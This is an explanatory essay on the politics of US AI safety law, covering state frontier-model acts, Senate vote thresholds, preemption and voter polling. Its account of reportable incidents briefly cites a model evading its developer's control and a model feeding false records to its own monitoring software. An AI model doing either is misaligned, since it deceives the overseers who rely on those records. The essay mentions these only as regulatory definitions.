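# Whether AI safety regulation can be a bipartisan national or international project

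## What AI safety regulation is and who can make it

AI safety regulation is the set of legal duties that governments place on AI developers to prevent severe harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that a model carries out without human direction. In the United States, only three states have enacted such laws so far: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Support from both parties in Congress and participation by other countries depend partly on what the rules require and partly on who has the power to make them.

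The three laws share most of their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California act, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains or starts to train such a model. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. The act addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State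 Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these thresholds almost word for word.

### What the rules ask of a developer

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Its framework would state which test result counts as too dangerous, what safeguards follow if a model reaches it, and how the company weighs the result before release. California's act lists ten topics that the plan must cover but leaves the content to the company, so no official decides which results are too dangerous. Once the plan is public, the company is legally required to follow it. In New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework,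 for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. One drawback is that a company that promises more exposes itself to more liability. California's legislators noted in the act that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so much of what the law did was make an existing practice mandatory.

All three laws require companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. An incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt, for example if a model in use inside the company feeds false records to the software that monitors it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York and Illinois give the company 72 hours from when it has grounds to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. If death or serious injury is imminent, all three states require a report within 24 hours.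 The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public gets a yearly summary with the names removed.

In an independent audit, an outsider checks the developer's account. Only Illinois requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three acts. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The act bars financial ties between the two and any payment that depends on the result, and it gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. If a company's framework promises a weapons test before every release, the auditor can ask for the test records and report any model released without them. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted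 copy of the auditor's report. The auditor checks compliance with the act, which largely means compliance with the company's own plan, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak plan could pass.

A power to stop a release goes further than any of this. California's legislature passed a bill with such a power, *SB 1047*, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden a developer to make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". If a company's tests showed that its model gave real help with a nerve agent, the company would have had to hold it back, even if its own plan allowed the release. The California State Assembly's staff analysis of the 2025 act describes that act as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch". None of the three enacted laws contains the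 vetoed power. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement on file, but this registration requirement covers owners, addresses, contacts and a fee, and does not depend on whether the model is safe.

Legislators write many other AI rules. A deepfake law typically punishes the person who makes or spreads a fabricated video. Rules on chatbots for children govern how a product treats its user, and hiring-bias rules fall mainly on employers who let software sort applicants. Data-center rules are mostly about electricity bills, land and water. The law firm ZwillGen's account of state bills similarly separates those on frontier models from those on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The parties divide differently on each subject. Each involves different victims and faces opposition from a different industry, so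 a lopsided vote for a deepfake bill is weak evidence of how the same legislators would vote on safety frameworks.

### Who can act

A state legislature can bind companies outside its borders. New York's act applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it covers a California company with customers in Manhattan. A company that sells one model nationwide will probably find it easier to keep one safety plan than several, so one large state's law can affect how companies operate across the country. A state cannot regulate the federal government, and all three acts exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

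Governors matter as much as legislators, because they can veto a bill or bargain over it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 legal alert, describes one such negotiation. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The governor signed it in December after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text nine months before the law was due to take effect. State law is fairly easy to change. A later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote, a court can strike it down, and Congress can override it.

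Congress can bind developers in every state at once, and only Congress can pass a statute that overrides state laws. Its acts are the hardest to pass and also the hardest to undo, because repealing one requires passing another.

The president can act alone by executive order, but an order is mainly an instruction to federal agencies. It can tell them what to test, what to buy or how to use powers that Congress has already given them. It cannot create a new duty for private companies unless a statute authorizes it, and it cannot cancel a state law. When President Donald Trump issued an order aimed at state AI laws, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that the California and New York requirements were still fully in force, because any challenge to them would need further agency action or a court case. The president who issued an order, or any later president,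 can revoke it with a signature.

Governments can also make agreements with one another. A treaty binds the governments that join it, but it generally binds a company only after the company's government has put the terms into domestic law. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, a larger share than an ordinary bill needs. A nonbinding declaration needs no vote, and any government that signed it can drop it.

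### How a federal bill becomes law

A member of either chamber of Congress introduces a bill, and a committee examines it. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, has a large say in whether the bill advances. The House of Representatives passes bills by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The Senate also needs only a simple majority for the final vote, but it must first agree to end debate.

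A minority can block a bill at that step with a filibuster. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, explains that senators once had to keep talking on the floor to delay a bill, but now one of them can just object. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can stop a bill that the majority supports. Budget bills are an exception and can pass with 51 votes, but they are strictly limited to spending and taxes, so a duty to report incidents would probably not qualify.

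Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, applied these thresholds to the Congress elected in November 2026. If every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, so Democrats would have to persuade 42 Republicans instead of four.

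Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies legislative gridlock, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might have to move so far from the Democrats' starting position that it would attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit near the center. If Binder is right, an AI safety law would probably pass the Senate with broad support or not at all.

Senators could get around the 60-vote rule, but Trump could still veto the bills they passed. A simple majority of senators could abolish the rule, though Mesa thinks a decisive fight over it is unlikely before the 2028 election because of the veto. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed keeping the threshold in general while letting bipartisan bills pass by simple majority, but adopting their plan would take 67 votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James,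 suggested in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, that Democrats could insert AI rules into the routine bills that Congress must pass every year. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoria

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It takes several forms, which affect the same state rule very differently. For example, a state might require frontier developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours while Congress considers a national deadline of 15 days.

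If Congress sets a 15-day deadline as a federal floor, states can still require a shorter one. The 72-hour rule stays in force, and developers in states that had no rule now have a deadline. If Congress sets the same 15 days as a ceiling, states cannot require a shorter deadline, and the 72-hour rule no longer applies. The two laws differ only in their clause about state law, so that clause can cause more argument than the duties themselves. A ceiling can also be strict. A national deadline of 24 hours would be stricter than the 72-hour rule it replaced, but states could not tighten it if circumstances changed.

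A moratorium, by contrast, bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, without necessarily replacing them. Under a three-year moratorium, the 72-hour rule might remain law, but the state could not enforce it. The developer would then have no deadline unless Congress had also written a national rule. The state could enforce its rule again when the three years ended.

Proposals can mix these forms. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Republicans in Congress were seeking support for language to block enforcement of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that combined a regulatory framework with time-limited preemption. GovTech's *Proposed Federal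 AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the draft covered state laws "related to AI development". The amount of state law it displaced would depend on how broad that phrase is. Any such bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a safety law does, so the filibuster protects existing state laws as well as obstructing a national one.

States have also prepared for a federal rule. All three acts let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has recognized as at least substantially equivalent. The hypothetical 15-day national deadline could qualify in California, which has the same limit, but would probably fail in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. California's act, in turn, preempts local rules on frontier developers adopted after January 1, 2025, according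 to the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

### The position in December 2026

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027, which will also give them the power to subpoena AI companies, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them. In the House they have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173, by the Associated Press count in ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, lists the three undecided House races, which are a Minnesota recount due for certification on December 8 and two Louisiana runoffs on December 12. Even if Democrats win all three, they will be 28 seats short of the number needed to override a veto. Trump,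 a Republican who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, keeps the veto until January 2029. There is no general federal AI safety law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that Congress was stalled on the subject in September, when some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until lawmakers passed safeguards. By AsiaOne's account, the outgoing Republican majority largely focused on promoting AI development and declined to pass restrictions.

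## What counts as bipartisan, and whether a law needs it

People call a policy bipartisan for at least four reasons. Voters of both parties may want it. Members of both parties may sponsor the bill, which means formally putting their names to it. Both parties may supply substantial votes for the bill, which makes it a bipartisan law if it passes. Or a law may survive after the party that passed it loses power.

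Support from both parties' voters, votes from both parties in Congress, and a law's survival often don't go together. In April 2013 the Senate voted on a proposal to require background checks for more gun sales. Polls had found large majorities of both parties' voters in favor, and a Democrat, Joe Manchin, and a Republican, Pat Toomey, sponsored it together. It got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed, and only four came from Republicans. In 1988 both parties voted in large numbers to expand Medicare, the federal health program for older people, to cover catastrophic illness. Congress repealed most of the expansion the next year, after protests from the retirees who had to pay for it. The Affordable Care Act passed the Senate in 2009 without a single Republican vote and remained law after a Republican president and Congress tried to repeal it.

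A Republican sponsor is only modest evidence that a Democratic AI bill can pass, because that sponsor may be the bill's only Republican supporter. A poll in which Republican voters favor safety testing is also only modest evidence.

### The votes a federal law needs in 2027

The usual argument for working with both parties starts with the number of votes a bill needs to pass. The table shows how many Republican votes a Democratic bill would need in the Congress that convenes in January 2027, if every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

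| | House of Representatives | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| The president signs | 0 (218 votes needed, Democrats have at least 259) | 4 (60 votes needed to end debate, Democrats have 56) |
| The president vetoes | 31 (290 votes needed) | 11 (67 votes needed) |

If the president is willing to sign, Democrats need only a few Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. A bill could pass with four Republican senators in favor and the other 40 against, which is close to a party-line vote and not bipartisan in any strong sense. Overriding a veto would require something much closer to strong bipartisan support, because a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of Republican representatives would have to vote against a president of their own party.

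The table also assumes that Democrats stay united. Gregory Wawro, a political scientist who has written a book on the filibuster, says in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene 2026) that nobody should expect the whole caucus to vote together. House Democrats can lose 41 of their own votes and still pass a bill, but in the Senate every Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. Five members of the Democratic caucus voted against the 2013 gun proposal (one of them, the majority leader, for procedural reasons), so it would have failed even if twice as many Republicans had voted for it.

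Political scientist Keith Krehbiel turned this kind of counting into a model in 1998 and called it pivotal politics. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) summarizes the model's main point, that a bill can move forward only if it suits the players who can block it. The model places senators in a line, which for AI would run from those who want the strictest rules to those who want none. Each senator has a preferred level of strictness and votes for a bill if it is closer to that level than current law is. The outcome depends on the senator whose vote brings the total up to the threshold. If there are 56 Democrats and they all want stricter rules than every Republican, the 60th senator in the line is the fourth most sympathetic Republican, whom the model calls the filibuster pivot. The 67th is the eleventh most sympathetic Republican, called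 the veto pivot.

As an invented example, let 0 stand for current federal law, with no general duties on developers, and 10 for the strictest rules anyone proposes. Suppose most Democrats want an 8, the fourth Republican wants a 2 and the eleventh wants a 1. The fourth Republican will accept anything below 4, because a 4 is as far from 2 as current law is. The eleventh will accept anything below 2. Democrats who want an 8 can get almost a 4 if the president will sign it, and almost a 2 if they have to override a veto. If the pivotal Republican prefers current law, Democrats get nothing, however large their majority, a situation Krehbiel calls gridlock.

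Historical tests have given the model only limited support, and it fits AI bills imperfectly because it places all positions on one scale, while AI bills involve at least two, one for how strict the duties are and one for what happens to state laws. A Republican who wants no new duties might accept some in return for a federal ceiling on state rules. That ceiling could lose the votes of Democrats who want states to stay free to go further, so the sponsors would have to recount their votes in both parties.

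Senate Democrats could try to lower the threshold. They would need 51 votes, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, and they have five to spare. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists four members of the caucus who publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. Narrower changes, such as exempting certain kinds of bills, seem to have wider support. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has declined to commit either way, according to Mesa.

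Any of these changes would remove the 4 from the table and leave the 11 and the 31. Philip Wallach, a scholar of Congress, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override Trump no longer look inconceivable, particularly on bills that return power from the president to Congress. A bill requiring the publication of safety frameworks would take no power from the president.

### The budget route and the Byrd rule

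Budget bills can avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule through reconciliation, which limits debate on them to 20 hours, so they can't be filibustered. In the early 1980s, committees began adding unrelated measures to these bills. Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 of them in a single bill in 1985, and the Byrd rule followed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out the rule's six tests. The two that matter most for AI require that a provision change federal spending or revenue, or set a necessary condition on it, and that the budgetary effect not be "merely incidental" to the provision's other purposes. The remaining tests exclude changes to Social Security, matters that belong to another committee, and various provisions that would worsen the deficit.

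Any senator can object to a particular passage. The presiding officer then rules on the objection, normally following the advice of the parliamentarian, the official who interprets the Senate's rules. If the objection succeeds, the passage comes out and the rest of the bill goes ahead. Setting the rule aside takes 60 votes, the threshold the majority was trying to avoid.

Suppose Democrats put a 72-hour incident-reporting duty into a budget bill. The duty would cost developers money but would hardly touch the federal budget, so it would fail the first test. Fines would bring in some revenue, but only as a by-product of the reporting duty. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, notes that in 2021 the parliamentarian advised against including a higher minimum wage on these grounds, even though official estimates showed substantial effects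 on the budget. She also advised against including legal status for some undocumented immigrants. The Democratic majority accepted both rulings.

In 2025, Republicans tried to use the budget route to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, and Weil argued that the moratorium plainly broke the rule. The Senate then made the moratorium a condition for states that wanted money from a $42.45 billion broadband program, to which the bill added $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian approved this version, reopened the question, and finally allowed the condition only on the new $500 million. Senators struck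 the moratorium from the bill a few days later.

The episode shows that a majority can attach AI policy to funding, but that would do little for a safety law because the conditions bind only those who want the money. A state may need help with broadband, but a company with billions in revenue can turn down a federal grant and the safety duties that come with it. Trump could also veto a budget bill. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that in the next Congress reconciliation is likely to be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool".

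Annual must-pass bills are a more promising vehicle because the Byrd rule does not apply to them, though they do need 60 votes in the Senate. According to the Niskanen Center's *Five lessons for lawmakers from Trump I*, more trade, immigration and housing bills of the past 30 years became law inside larger packages than on their own. But apart from the occasional reconciliation bill, these packages rarely include heavily partisan items. A safety provision would probably succeed in one only as long as neither party saw it as the other's cause.

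### How federal laws usually pass

The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee examined the recorded House and Senate votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016. In every Congress of that period, an average of more than 71% of the minority party's House members voted for new laws. For landmark laws, the average was 66%. About a third of landmark laws passed the House despite opposition from most of the minority party, and about a fifth passed the Senate that way. Although polarization grew a great deal over those decades, minority support in the House showed no clear trend.

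A count of enacted laws leaves out the bills that died, so Curry and Lee also listed 254 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2016. The majority got nothing on 49% of them. It got most of what it wanted over the opposition of most of the other party, and without the endorsement of any of that party's top leaders, on only ten (4%). Nine of those ten victories came when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and the tenth was a budgeting rule that needed no presidential signature. So in 32 years, no majority won this kind of victory on a bill that a president of the other party had to sign, which is the situation Democrats will face in January.

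The data stop in 2016. Since then, each party has passed very large laws on its own, including the pandemic relief package of 2021 and the budget law of 2025. Both passed through reconciliation, but the Byrd rule largely keeps AI safety requirements out of reconciliation bills.

Party-line laws are rare, but that doesn't show that seeking the other party's support improves a given bill's chances. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues come closer to testing that. They took the public bills introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016 and calculated, for each member, the average share of a bill's cosponsors who came from the other party. For example, Representative Robert Aderholt, a Republican, had two bills with cosponsors in 2013–14. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one and two of the three on the other, so his figure was 0.53. The researchers compared these figures with a score for how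 far each member's bills got, which averages 1.0.

Members of Congress who drew a larger share of their cosponsors from the other party were more effective at advancing their bills. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, about 19 percentage points, was associated with an effectiveness score 0.08 higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate, or 6 to 8% of the average. The comparison is largely between the same member's record in different Congresses, so the result does not simply reflect differences in skill between members. The benefit peaked when about half of the cosponsors came from each party, and it did not shrink as polarization grew.

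The effect looks small next to others in the same analysis. Being in the House majority was associated with a score 0.79 higher, and chairing a committee with a score 2.77 higher. The study also covers all of a member's bills, most of which are minor, and an uncontroversial bill may attract cosponsors because it was going to pass anyway. For an AI safety bill, the study suggests that a sympathetic committee chair would help far more than a few extra cosponsors from the other party, and from January all the committee chairs will be Democrats.

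The next two years still look unpromising for a major law by either route. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* sorts all 17,663 public laws of the period by significance and finds that fewer landmark laws pass when different parties hold Congress and the presidency. Mayhew's well-known claim that divided government makes no difference to Congress's output has not held up well.

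### Whether bipartisan laws last longer

The last premise is that a law one party passes alone will be undone when the other party regains power. That is true of executive orders, as Trump showed when he revoked Joe Biden's order on AI. It is much less obvious for statutes, because repealing one takes 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, the same requirements that made it hard to pass.

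The best-known study of the question, Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), examined which significant federal laws later Congresses amended. It found instead that laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. They argue that a unified coalition can write what it wants and protect it from later change, while a divided one settles for a bargain that nobody much likes. Congress also amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government.

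The finding is weaker evidence against bipartisanship than it first appears. "Diverse" here refers mainly to divided government and disagreement between the House and the Senate, not to the number of votes each party supplied. The finding also covers all amendments, including those that strengthen the law. Frequent amendment may be desirable for AI rules, because a statute that defines frontier models by 10²⁶ training operations could miss dangerous models once developers can train them with fewer.

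A law's durability also depends on enforcement. A hostile administration can leave a statute in place but decline to enforce it, and developers who expect that will spend less on compliance. Support from both parties might protect a law against this, but none of these studies measures enforcement. On current evidence, the strongest argument for bipartisanship is the number of votes needed to pass a law, and the weakest is that bipartisan support makes the law more durable.

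### The case for a one-party route

Some advocates conclude from American history that a law does not need bipartisan support. A party that adopts a cause brings it donors, activists and committee chairs, and can pass laws to advance it when the party wins. The ten outright victories in Curry and Lee's list include the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, the law that lets Americans register to vote when they get a driver's license, and the financial reforms of 2010. These are substantial laws, and seeking broad agreement might have made them much weaker.

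Democrats cannot have a president of their own before January 2029, and even then they would need 60 senators or a change to the filibuster to pass a law without Republican votes. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems before that date has to weigh a strong law that might pass in 2029 against a modest one that might pass sooner. A party with unified control of a state can usually act at once, because most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule.

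The complaint that bipartisan bills are weak has some theoretical support. In the invented example above, Democrats who wanted an 8 got less than a 4. Whether that is a bad bargain depends on what happens next. Later Congresses might strengthen a weak federal law, and Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that Congress does reopen compromises. But the law might equally reduce the pressure for a stronger one, and if it capped how strict state rules could be, it could leave the country with weaker rules than some states have now.

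Negotiation also takes time, and an opponent can prolong it until it is too late to pass a bill. But a party can also waste time acting alone. President Bill Clinton's health plan never reached a final vote in a Congress that his party controlled, as Stevenson recounts, and narrower bipartisan health bills passed later. In 2027 and 2028 Democrats give up little by negotiating, because they cannot enact anything alone. Their alternative, which Wallach expects them to choose, is to pass popular bills that they expect Trump to veto, to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election. This would be a reasonable way to campaign, but it would also put most Republicans on record against AI safety rules, which could make their votes harder to get later.

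Another objection is that parties are the wrong units to count, because some Democrats and some Republicans oppose these rules, thinking the risks are speculative or the costs too high. In California, a Democratic legislature passed SB 1047 and a Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. The objection is correct, but it weakens the case for relying on one party more than the case for a bipartisan law, because a party that cannot count on its own members needs votes from the other.

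### The debate among AI safety advocates

People who work on AI safety have argued about this for years, often on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a forum post written while Republicans held power, warns that the subject is already starting to look left-wing. It recommends that safety organizations become formally nonpartisan and make no endorsements, except perhaps on AI safety itself. It also argues that Republican support will matter a great deal even if the party loses the next election. Republicans have since lost that election, and the four and eleven senators in the table support this argument.

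Others wanted to go further and work with Republicans on Republican terms. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration* advises safety projects to look for common ground with the party's developing AI platform and to stress the national interest. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, a newsletter essay from before Trump's second term, argued that Trump and his party were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. The next two years did not support that claim, at least in legislation.

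Some skeptics on these forums say that partisan efforts have produced plenty of major policy, and that even a party in the minority has useful tools. Others think there is no real choice, because every cause ends up with exactly one of the two parties. That second claim is too strong, because most federal laws receive many minority-party votes. One reply from the bipartisan side is that advocates should refuse to endorse a bill until it has sponsors from both parties. This rule would screen out purely partisan bills, but it would not guarantee enough votes to pass a bill, as the 2013 gun vote showed.

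*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* proposes that advocates put effort into choosing the next president, who could slow AI development and require safety measures. The post discusses the objection that AI safety should stay nonpartisan. Election work can be compatible with that aim, because both parties hold primaries and advocates could press candidates in each. If both nominees favored safety rules, a presidential veto would not be an obstacle, whoever won. If only one did, the rules would depend on that party winning, and a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

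## What Republican and Democratic voters want

Most Democrats and most Republicans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI, though the Republican majority is smaller and less certain. The two parties' voters also disagree about whom to trust to regulate it and how much to worry that China will get ahead.

### Concern about AI

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Republicans chose "more concerned" more often than Democrats in 2021 and again in 2023, when the figures were 59% and 46%. By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, the parties were nearly even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now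 equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021, while Republican concern had fallen nine points since 2023.

Democrats now seem more worried about AI than Republicans. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an October survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither survey repeated Pew's question, so the size of the change since 2025 is uncertain.

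Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Support for regulation

Republican support for AI regulation depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center let people choose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount" of regulation. Navigator asked whether they wanted more or less. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a Fox News poll that asked whether rules should put protecting the public interest or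 promoting innovation first. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, asked people to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation at all. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) covers a Vanderbilt University poll that asked whether people favored regulating AI.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
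|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February 17–March 20, 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg, second wave | June 16–July 19, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
| Vanderbilt, in Axios | Released in March | Favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Fox News, in Balara | May 15–18, 1,002 registered voters | Public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% |
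| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Navigator Research | Early October | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% |

Republican support for regulation is highest when the alternative offered is hardest to defend, such as no regulation at all. The Republican majority is slim when people can say that the current amount is about right. Annenberg's first wave included 510 Republicans, too few to distinguish 53% from an even split with confidence.

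Among all respondents, the more balanced questions give similar answers. In Annenberg's two waves, 65% and then 68% wanted more regulation, as did 66% in Navigator's survey. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, found that 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, while 26% would leave it to the market. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65% preferred required review. About two thirds is probably a better estimate of public demand for regulation than the figures of 80 or 90% that make headlines.

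Those higher figures usually come from questions about a particular duty. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Even if all the opponents were Republicans, they would be a minority of Republicans, who make up more than a quarter of adults. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults, in which 89% wanted companies to publish safety-test results, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. None of the three state laws includes a power to block systems.

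Republican and Democratic voters favor somewhat different policies. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72% to 61%) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%). Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards (67% to 61%). Support for a formal review before release was almost equal, at 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats.

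The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. Half of voters would let states act until Congress does, and another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. When Annenberg asked which level of government should take the lead in regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were unsure. The two results are compatible because many people would like a national law but don't want Congress to remove state laws before it has written one.

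All of these interviews took place before the November election, so they can't show whether the Democratic victory has changed how Republican voters see the issue.

### Trust in the government and in AI companies

Voters can want AI rules without trusting the government to write them. In 2024, with Joe Biden in office, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, Democrats were more skeptical than Republicans, 74% to 61%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

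This reversal barely shows in the national total, which rose only from 62% to 67%. Fox News likewise found in January 2026 that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, a share that has barely changed since 2023. The most likely explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. If so, a law that gives a federal agency wide discretion will worry whichever party is out of power. Rules that rely on outside auditors may have an advantage. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% the AI companies.

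Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. In 2024, Pew found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, the figures were 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar change in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, with a gap of only one point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so Republicans had less reason to see it as an ally.

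Most Republicans still distrust AI companies. But if Republican trust in them keeps rising while Democratic trust falls, a bill presented as a way to restrain big AI firms will probably appeal to fewer Republicans.

### Safety and the race with China

The clearest policy disagreement is over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted April 3–7, in which a majority said they would accept stricter rules even if that meant ceding the American lead in AI to China. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favored the stricter rules than opposed them.

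Politico's September poll, summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), was less encouraging for supporters of regulation. Although 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters cared especially about keeping the lead.

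Change Research asked about stricter rules, while Politico asked about slowing down. Someone could oppose slowing down and still want companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, since this would hardly delay a new model. Answers also seem to depend on how a question describes the drawbacks of slower development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% accepted slower development, but the question did not mention China. Balara (2025) reports that when a Fox News poll mentioned China in December 2025, about eight in ten registered voters still preferred careful to rapid development. However, that question did not say that careful development would put the United States behind.

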